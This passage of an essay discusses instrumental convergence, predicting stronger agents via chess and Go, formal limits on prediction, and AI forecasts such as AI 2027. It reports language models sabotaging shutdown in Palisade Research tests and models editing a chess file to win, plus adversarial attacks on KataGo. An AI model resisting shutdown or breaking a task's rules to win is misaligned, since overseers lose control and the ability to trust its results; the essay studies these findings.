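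A simple case shows where such tendencies come from. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the machine can choose among three others. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four, so it will usually choose that door. But if its desires will change at random before it reaches the room, it can expect only an arbitrary one of the three outcomes. The extra options are then no longer valuable to it, and in a simple model it prefers the second door just half the time.

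The preference for leaving less to chance is weaker. Suppose the machine can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and the value it places on each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will choose the coin toss about 29% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time, because the coin toss is worth the average of two values, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single value.

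Whether the preference for more options favours survival depends on how we count the outcomes. A machine that is off makes no more choices, so if being off counts as one outcome and staying on leads to a choice of 99 others, a machine with random desires will choose to stay on 99 times out of 100. But the world can continue in countless ways after a machine goes off, and the machine might care about those and influence them beforehand, as people do when they write a will. The mathematics doesn't determine which way of counting is right.

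Gallow concluded that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. His result is relevant because advocates often say that convergence holds for almost any goal. It tells us less about the machines people are likely to build, since companies don't choose goals at random. They want systems that finish jobs in the real world, and to do that a system usually has to be running and have access to computers and money. The chess robot's reasoning still applies to goals of this kind. However, companies can also train their systems to accept being turned off, which is the kind of countermeasure Omohundro allowed for.

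In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) reached a conclusion between the two. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubted that people could predict much from it. Often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a ship or a laboratory gives more power depends on the agent's plan. He thought the claim would be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any plan.

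Researchers have also begun to test whether existing AI systems resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple tasks and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. Two Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and the models they tested stopped sabotaging the shutdown when told clearly that it took priority. In Palisade's later tests, some models still interfered after being told explicitly not to, and how often they did so depended heavily on the wording.

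Omohundro predicted this behaviour, but its sensitivity to wording suggests that these models had no stable goal that led them to protect themselves. They may have learned during training to get past any obstacle to finishing a task. In that case, we can learn a good deal from the results about how companies train their models, but much less about what a superintelligence with some other goal would do.

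## Predicting a stronger chess player

Chess and Go programs play far better than any human, so they are a small and well-measured case of a weaker mind trying to predict a stronger one. In a difficult position, a spectator usually can't predict the program's next move, but can be almost certain who will win.

### Unknown moves, known winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this combination in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he wrote that he can't predict exactly where a superior player will move, but can predict that the move will lead to a win for that player. In *Belief in Intelligence*, posted the next day, he asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than another grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either player, because he can only look for the best move himself, so his belief affects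 only his prediction of the result.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI, explains why a stronger player's moves have to be uncertain. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers therefore could no longer predict all its moves once they had made it stronger than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident about the result.

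We know more about how the game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about the next move from either program, but you expect different results from their games.

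Suppose ten positions in a game each offer two moves that look equally good to you, but one of them loses. You assign each move a 50% chance of being played. Deep Blue can tell which move loses, so it gets all ten right. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using your probabilities, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. You know that Deep Blue's choices depend on which move is better, but your probabilities leave this out. A surprising move from Deep Blue should therefore worry you, because it has probably found something you missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

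Readers of the 2008 posts objected that much simpler things also reach a predictable result through unpredictable steps. A pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom, and a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room near that temperature although nobody knows when the heating will come on. Another reader pointed out a difference between the pinball and Kasparov. Someone who knew the chances of each bounce could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, but knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the result unless one also knows that he is trying to win. The thermostat is a fairer objection because, like Kasparov, it selects its actions for their result. It suggests that this kind of prediction needs no special theory of intelligence, which makes the prediction less remarkable but more trustworthy.

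### How confident the prediction can be

Chess ratings put a number on this confidence. In the Elo system only the difference between two ratings matters, as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess*. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the usual formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player's expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. With a 400-point advantage, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and with an 800-point advantage it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Because draws count toward it, the expected score can be higher than the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

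| Rating advantage | Expected score per game | Chance that the weaker player wins a nine-game match, if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 1 in 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | about 1 in 1,750 |
| 800 | 0.99 | about 1 in 86 million |

The winner of a chess match is easier to predict when the match has more games, but the chance of predicting every move in a game shrinks with each move. If you can guess a grandmaster's next move correctly 60% of the time, your chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is about 1 in 750 million. Even with 90% accuracy, it is only 1.5%.

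Predicting a stronger player's individual moves can still be fairly easy. Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* examines a game from the 2006 world championship in which 29 of Vladimir Kramnik's last 32 moves matched a computer program's choices. This looked suspicious to people who thought he might be cheating, but 21 of the moves were completely forced and another five were ties between equally good moves. A modest player could have predicted many of the forced moves, since even the strongest player has to get out of check.

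### Changing the goal, the opponent or the rules

The prediction that the stronger player will win depends on a known goal, a measured advantage and a closed set of rules. Ordinary chess has all three, but few other situations do.

Yudkowsky also gives an example outside chess, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the friend's skill would make that outcome more certain.

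A small doubt about the stronger player's goal can matter more than a large difference in ability. If there is a 5% chance that the player has taken a bribe to lose, an 800-point rating advantage gives an expected score of 0.94 instead of 0.99. An honest player would have the same expected score with an advantage of only about 480 points. Making the player stronger can't raise the expected score above 0.95.

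An observer who doesn't know a machine's goal can still look for signs of it. If the machine's past actions have all led to one kind of result, that result may be its goal. Arbital also imagines finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables are there to carry power efficiently, even without knowing what the power is for. This is instrumental convergence applied to engineering. But we would still know little about whether we would like the result.

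A prediction based on a rating advantage is only as reliable as the record of games behind it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines all the world's grandmasters working together against the program AlphaZero, with a day for each move. The writer would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one. If we ignore draws, an 800-point Elo advantage would give AlphaZero only a 37% chance of doing this, and a 95% chance would require an advantage of about 1,300 points. AlphaZero might have such an advantage, but nobody has played the match, and a day of joint analysis for each move could improve human play considerably.

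More ability also stops helping when the task limits how well anyone can do. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent. Good play is already known because the rules are so simple, so a superintelligence's moves wouldn't be very surprising either. In chess, a player left with only a king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

Predictions about a chess game usually assume that the players will follow the rules. In 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to beat a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Judging by ratings, the models should have lost. Some of them instead edited the file that stored the position, giving themselves a winning board. A prediction based on chess strength alone would have been wrong about those games, because the models could do things other than make chess moves.

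Outside games, nobody has a complete list of the available actions. A more capable agent may also know facts that we don't, and win in a way we couldn't have recognised as promising. A wider choice of actions can make a capable agent more likely to reach its goal, but it also makes the side effects much harder to foresee. Side effects don't matter in a chess game, but people care a great deal about what else a machine does while trying to cure a disease.

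### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known surprising move by a machine came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On move 37 of the second game (counting both players' moves), AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts would normally have considered too high. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would choose the move. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and then the match, 4–1.

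Experts had not foreseen the move, and most had not foreseen the result either. Before the match, Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo's goal was known and the rules were fixed, but nobody had measured its advantage over Lee. The only professional it had publicly beaten was Fan Hui, the European champion, who was much weaker than Lee. A year later, a newer version had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, so a win was easy to predict, although its moves were no easier to foresee.

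How a spectator should have reacted to move 37 depended on how strong they thought AlphaGo was. Someone who already believed it was stronger than Lee had reason to see the strange move as bad news for him, while someone who thought it weaker had reason to see a blunder. A surprising move from a strong player is probably good, but the surprise alone doesn't show that it is. In the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant move as unlikely as move 37, and AlphaGo replied with strange moves that were mistakes and lost.

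### How KataGo lost to a weak player

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a case in which results are much harder to predict from playing strength. Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

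Its main method was to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until the stones were lost. The attack could still succeed when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. A Go expert among the researchers learned to use the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

Elo ratings can't describe these results. The attacking program's 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. Amateurs who beat the attacking program would be rated higher still, so by the formula they should beat KataGo at least 97% of the time, but in ordinary play they would lose almost every game to it. A single rating per player works only if players who beat a stronger opponent also tend to beat weaker ones.

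KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence, a different neural network design, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences. A new ring attack won 56% of games against one of the 2024 versions of KataGo, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. That was less than the original success rate, which suggests that the training made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

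KataGo's goal was known, the rules of Go were fixed, and thousands of games had confirmed its advantage. But its opponents in those games had been trying to play good Go, not looking for one specific flaw. An advantage measured in past games therefore supports predictions only about games against similar opponents.

This gives some hope to anyone facing a more capable machine, but less than it might seem. The attackers trained over a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its losses. A superintelligence might not let people practise against it, and might fix a weakness after the first defeat. The failure is also bad news for people who rely on a machine's competence, because a system that does excellent work for years could still fail badly on a rare kind of problem.

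### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn the observation about stronger players into a theorem. He claimed to prove that people can't precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
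2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step is the weak one, because it assumes that the person reaches the predictions by thinking as well as the superintelligence does. But if a chess program always gives the same reply in the same position, anyone with a copy can predict every move by entering the position and seeing what the copy does. That person can play as well as the program while using the copy, as Arbital's argument requires, but is no better at chess without it. Similarly, if an honest superintelligence announced its next decision, a child could predict it.

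A person could also predict a machine's decision correctly without being as intelligent as the machine, if they took a year to work out what it decided in a second. In practice, such a prediction would usually come too late.

The argument works better if the person has no copy, no announcement and no extra time, and must predict every decision across all the tasks at which the machine is superior. The conclusion is then close to the definition of "superior". The argument also applies only to complete prediction. Someone who predicts 95% of a machine's decisions hasn't matched its ability if the other 5% are the difficult ones. In the example with ten positions, you could predict hundreds of obvious moves and still lose because of the ten you couldn't judge.

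Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that unpredictability doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical predictions, and that we can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a version of his paper with a more exact subtitle, in which the claim is only that nobody can accurately predict *all* the actions of a smarter agent.

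His rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Noughts and crosses is one exception. A player who moves at random is another, since they are far less intelligent than a grandmaster but harder to predict. The rule might hold on average for intelligent agents in complicated situations, but nobody has measured the relation.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from the proof, because we can sometimes know that every action open to a machine is harmless without knowing which it will choose. A chess program that can only print legal moves won't crash a car, however well it plays. Such guarantees become harder to give as a machine gets more ways to affect the world, but that is an engineering problem the proof doesn't address.

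### Checking a plan instead of predicting it

People may not need to predict a plan if they can check it before anyone carries it out. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer. The person who checks it doesn't have to be as good at arithmetic as the person who found it.

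*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, by the computer scientist Nada Amin, proposes using this difference for systems that modify themselves. Each change would have to come with a mathematical proof, so that people could establish properties of the whole system even as its code changes. A language model could search for the change and its proof, and a simple program could check the proof line by line. Checking the proof takes no insight, but somebody has to state in advance what it should guarantee. "The program never deletes this file" is much easier to write in mathematical form than "the program does nothing its users would regret".

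Some plans are also hard to check after we have seen them. Some professional Go players misjudged AlphaGo's move 37 even though they could study it for as long as they liked. To confirm that a chess move wins, a player has to find an answer to every good reply, which may be nearly as hard as finding the move. Nobody can work through all the possible responses to a plan that will affect a country over decades. Checking therefore helps most when a plan comes with a short proof or its parts can be tested separately.

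### Approving a smarter successor

A machine that designs a better machine has the same problem as the weaker chess player. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers an agent that has to decide whether to build a more intelligent successor. If the agent could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be just as intelligent. It therefore has to approve the successor for general reasons, such as the successor's goals and how it makes decisions. The paper calls this reasoning Vingean reflection.

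The standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the best expected result, is poorly suited to reasoning about a stronger agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the theory assumes agents already know every logical consequence of what they know. Such an agent would know the best possible plan, so if it knew that its successor was rational, it could work out exactly what the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares instead reviewed work on agents that rely on formal proofs. They considered this the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they didn't expect real machines to make all their decisions that way.

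Suppose an agent takes an action only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It might reason as follows.

1. The successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action is safe.
2. If the axioms prove that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

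The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's design, without knowing any of its future actions. The second step causes the trouble, though it looks harmless. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" only if it can prove P.

The false statement 0 = 1 shows why. If the axioms proved "if these axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", they would also prove that they never prove 0 = 1, since 0 isn't 1. They would thus prove their own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do this. Löb's theorem extends the restriction to every statement the system can't prove.

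The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if its own axioms already prove that the action is safe. It can't approve all the successor's future actions at once. It would have to examine them one by one, which requires detailed foresight it doesn't have. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. For example, an agent might have a basic set of axioms and ten more, added one at a time, each stating that everything the previous axioms prove is true. It can approve a successor with nine of the extra axioms, which can approve one with eight, and so on until the tenth successor has none. Each machine would trust less mathematics than its designer, even if it were more intelligent.

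Trusting successors without a good reason creates a different problem. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it decides not to, because it trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox.

According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the problem becomes much easier if the successor only proves theorems and does not act. Its designer can then check each proof before acting on it. This gives up some of the benefit of a smarter successor, since every action has to wait for the less intelligent designer.

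Another approach uses probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. The paper proves that a certain kind of agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But that agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. A second result covers agents that decide one situation at a time. It assumes that the agent already considers its own decisions good, an assumption the paper acknowledges as bold. Both results are presented as sketches.

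The Löbian obstacle therefore limits certainty but doesn't stop machines from building better machines. Developers of chess programs routinely approve successors without proof. They let a new version play thousands of games against the old one and keep it if it scores better, without knowing what it will play in future games. This is enough for a chess program, because a hidden weakness would only make it lose a few games. The Go program KataGo had passed similar tests, but they hadn't revealed that an opponent could beat it with a strategy involving a ring of stones.

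## Limits on predicting any agent

A spectator can't foresee a chess program's moves because the program is better at chess. Writers on superintelligence also cite results from computer science, physics and philosophy as proof that some behaviour is unpredictable. Most of these results apply just as well to very simple systems, so they give little reason to expect a more intelligent agent to be harder to predict.

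### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a checker could always give the right answer, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code. This program would stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

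Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a program adds 1 to whatever number it receives. The proof shows how such a test could be used to solve the halting problem.

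1. Suppose a tester can always tell whether a program adds 1.
2. Take any program A, with its input, and ask whether it ever stops.
3. Write a program B that receives a number, runs A first, ignores A's result and then adds 1 to the number.
4. If A stops, B adds 1. If A runs forever, B never produces anything.
5. So the tester's verdict on B also tells us whether A stops, which no program can always do.

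The same proof works if B does something harmful in its last step instead of adding 1. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) therefore lists "harm humans" as an undecidable property.

But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. A program consisting of the instruction "print 7, then stop" will obviously print 7 and stop. Rice noted that there would be "special methods for particular functions". People who want a safe machine only need to judge the program they plan to run, and they can choose one that is easy to judge.

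*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from a limited set of operations that engineers have already proved safe, and requiring the systems always to stop. This avoids Rice's theorem. But operations that are each safe can be dangerous together, as some medicines are, so the approach works only for kinds of safety that still hold when the operations are combined.

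Rice's theorem also covers only the results a program produces, not how it produces them. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that we can easily check whether a program has ten internal states by counting them in its design, even though some programs have ten and others don't. We can also find out whether a program answers a particular question within a million steps by running it for that long. If being intelligent partly means answering quickly enough, Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. It may still be impossible to test every machine for intelligence, but this theorem doesn't rule out such a test.

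None of this depends on how intelligent the program is. A program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards, and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, takes a few lines of code and has no intelligence. Yet mathematicians spent more than 250 years without working out whether it would ever stop. The theorem also applies to every kind of predictor. Fox argues that even a very intelligent machine almost certainly couldn't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. If so, a superintelligence couldn't write a universal checker for its successors either.

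### Computational irreducibility

Some processes can be predicted without working through every step. One example is a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, where a cell is black at the next step if it or either neighbour is black now. The black region grows by one cell at each end in every step, so after a million steps it has 2,000,001 cells.

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. His best-known candidate is rule 30, which also works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell or its right neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it copies its left neighbour. If the row starts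 with one black cell, that cell's colours over successive steps are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and the sequence continues without any obvious pattern.

Proving that no shortcut exists is hard, and Wolfram has offered prize money for solving problems about rule 30. He suspects that the rule's computation is as sophisticated as a human brain's, and he thinks that if so, nobody could "outrun" it. If he is right, a rule that fits in two sentences is already as irreducible as a mind, and more intelligence wouldn't make a system more irreducible. Even if he is wrong about brains, rule 30 would still be an example of something that is very hard to predict but not intelligent.

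An irreducible process can't be predicted in fewer steps, but a faster computer can carry out those steps in less time. Someone who colours in a cellular automaton by hand at one row a minute needs almost 17 hours for a thousand rows, while a laptop can work out the last row in well under a second. A person can therefore predict an irreducible process exactly if their computer runs the steps faster than the process does. This is little help in predicting a superintelligence, which would probably run on some of the fastest computers available, but the obstacle would be its hardware rather than its intelligence.

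Forecasters can also try to predict less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied all 256 rules of the same type as rule 30. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that described the blocks correctly. They found one for 240 of the 256, though some of the new rules were no easier to predict than the old ones. They found none for the other 16, including rule 30, and didn't know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

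The cellular automaton rule 146 produces a pattern of cells that looks random. We can group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all three cells are black. A black block then stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so a run of black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps. A run of 100 black blocks is gone after 150 steps, and we can predict this without following the individual cells.

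A predictable summary isn't always useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found an easily predictable summary of rule 110, which can carry out any computation and was the only rule of this type that they knew to be irreducible. That summary amounts to the fact that one particular pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Irreducibility therefore doesn't rule out useful predictions, but the questions we care about may not be among the easy ones.

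### Chaos

A chaotic system follows exact laws, but small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. A forecast of any one molecule's path fails after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is still easy to predict.

We can calculate how far ahead a forecast reaches if we know how fast errors grow. Let e be the error in the first measurement, T the time an error takes to double, and E the largest error that leaves the forecast useful. After n doublings the error is e × 2ⁿ, which reaches E when n is log₂(E/e). So

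forecast range = T × log₂(E/e)

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Making the measurements a thousand times as precise halves the error about ten times, which adds about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise, which no instrument could achieve, however clever its designer.

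The limit for weather seems to be stricter. Lutsko (2019) explains in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so an error in a gust of wind doubles sooner than an error in a storm. Each halving of the error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, all possible improvements together would add less than four days. The same sum that limits forecasts here makes Solomonoff's computers infinitely fast after four years.

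In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a limit on how far ahead some systems can be predicted. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, he suggested that two states of such a system that differ only slightly will, within a finite time, differ as much as two states picked at random. Leung's *Weather Predictability* puts the limit for weather at about two weeks, however small the initial error is.

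The two-week figure is less secure than the reasoning. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1960s estimate that errors double every five days, and Encyclopedia.pub cites later studies in which errors took more than two weeks to stop growing. But even if the limit were three or four weeks, next year's weather still could not be predicted in detail.

A superintelligence faces the same limit when it predicts the world. It could build better instruments and models, but it couldn't know today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year. If its plan depended on a dry day, it would have to wait for one or change the plan to work in the rain.

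Agents can often get round this limit by correcting errors as they arise, as a thermostat does. This makes next month's indoor temperature much easier to predict than the temperature outside. A more capable agent can correct more kinds of disturbance, which makes the results it wants more predictable. Chaos is therefore no reason to expect outcomes to become harder to predict as agents become more intelligent, and in some cases they are more likely to become easier to predict.

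### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can scientifically predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and we can't know today what we will discover tomorrow. For example, a physicist in 1900 could not have predicted the theory of relativity in full without discovering it.

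This is true of discoveries that nobody has made, if predicting a discovery means stating it in full. But a teacher can predict exactly what a pupil will find in a school experiment, because the teacher already knows the answer.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out predicting that a discovery will come. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev saw a gap in his table of the elements and predicted an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density about six times that of water. Four years later a French chemist found the metal, gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density 5.9 times that of water.

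People can also predict what a discovery would make possible. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and release enormous energy, perhaps in a bomb. He didn't know which element would do this, and chemists in Berlin didn't split the uranium atom until five years later. Good made the same kind of prediction when he described what an ultraintelligent machine could do without knowing how to build one.

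Predictions like these are possible but not reliable. In the same month that Szilard had his idea, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Popper accepted that social scientists could predict some developments under stated conditions, but he rejected the belief that history as a whole follows laws that allow us to foretell it.

This limit becomes tighter if superintelligence speeds up discovery. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, a forecast that depended on the details of those discoveries could be out of date within that year. A billion copies of ordinary researchers could have the same effect, so superhuman intelligence isn't essential. Yampolskiy's proof about smarter machines resembles Popper's argument but concerns decisions instead of discoveries. Both apply only to complete predictions.

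### An agent that does the opposite

A prediction can also fail because the person it concerns finds out about it. An insurer might refuse to cover a driver who seems likely to have an accident, and the refusal might make him careful enough to avoid one. Keeping the prediction secret usually prevents this. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that secrecy doesn't help if the agent can work out the prediction for itself.

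Suppose an agent has at least two options and cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option it takes. It knows all the facts the predictor is using and has time to work out what they imply before choosing. If the facts implied that the agent would turn left, the agent would work this out too and turn right. So the predictor's facts either imply something false or imply nothing about which way the agent will turn.

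An agent can behave this way without being especially clever. Scriven noted that it would be simple to program a computer to do so, and Turing's contrary program uses the same trick. Once the agent has turned right, an observer can explain exactly why, even though nobody could have predicted the turn.

If the agent can't work out the prediction, it can choose at random, which works better when it has more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country can defend only one city, and the defence stops 75% of attacks on that city. If the attacker picks one of two cities at random, the defence has about a 37.5% chance of success. With five cities, the chance falls to 15%. A more capable agent may have more options, which would make it harder to predict.

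In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in the argument, which assumes that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the agent's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's own reasoning, and the agent has to work through the predictor's reasoning, which includes the agent's.

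Suppose a predictor and an agent calculate equally fast, and each can finish only if it has at least an hour more than the other. They can't both finish, because each would need more time than the other. If the predictor has ten hours and the agent has five, the predictor finishes. The agent has to choose without knowing the prediction, so the prediction comes true. If the agent has ten hours and the predictor has five, the predictor can't finish and can only guess.

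The predictor can't avoid being wrong by secretly reversing its prediction at the last moment, because an agent with enough time would work out the reversal too and act against the final prediction.

Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there could be some agent able to evade it. Scriven wanted to show something stronger, that there could be one agent that no predictor could ever predict. The stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one does not mean that one whole number is larger than all the others. Lewis and Richardson also found no reason to believe that the predictor and the agent could always both finish their calculations, and this objection seems decisive against Scriven's claim.

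The weaker conclusion still matters for superintelligence because it gives an advantage to the agent that can calculate more. A superintelligence could evade our predictions and could also predict people who were trying to evade its own. But it would evade our predictions only if it wanted to surprise us more than it wanted whatever it would have to give up. A chess program would have to lose to disprove the prediction that it will win, so a program whose main goal is to win won't try.

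The five results rule out different things, and only the last two give any reason to expect more intelligent agents to be harder to predict.

| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves open | Does the limit grow with the agent's intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | One method that decides a question about behaviour for every program | Proofs about particular programs, especially ones designed to make proof easy | No |
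| Computational irreducibility | Finding the exact result with far fewer steps than the process takes | Running a copy on a faster computer, and predicting some summaries | No. Very simple rules may already be irreducible |
| Chaos | Detailed forecasts far ahead, even with much better measurements | Averages, seasons and results that an agent keeps correcting towards | No. Better correction can make results more predictable |
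| Popper's argument | Stating in full a discovery that nobody has made | Predicting that a discovery will come, or what it would make possible | Indirectly, if intelligence speeds up discovery |
| Scriven's argument, as corrected by Lewis and Richardson | Predicting an agent that wants to evade the predictor and can out-calculate it | Predicting agents that calculate less, or results they care about more than surprise | Yes, if intelligence brings more computing power or more options |

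## Forecasts of AI progress made in 2025 and 2026

People can forecast when superintelligence will arrive despite these limits. Good and Vinge had little data to support the dates they named, but recent forecasters have test scores, staff surveys and company revenues. Some of their predictions can already be checked.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a story about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI systems outdo the best human programmers in March 2027, an intelligence explosion is under way by the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives around the start of 2028. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

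Kokotajlo and colleagues gave many exact figures because they thought claims about the future were usually too vague to check. For example, they forecast that the best coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The best scores that summer were about 75%.

The title *AI 2027* made the forecast look more definite than it was. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but the most likely year can be earlier than the median, the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls after 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had already slipped to 2028 before publication,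 and other authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The blog suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

After 2025 ended, the authors compared the year with their scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to about 75%. If everything in the scenario took proportionally longer, the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028 at the 65% pace, or about October 2027 at the 75% pace, instead of March 2027.

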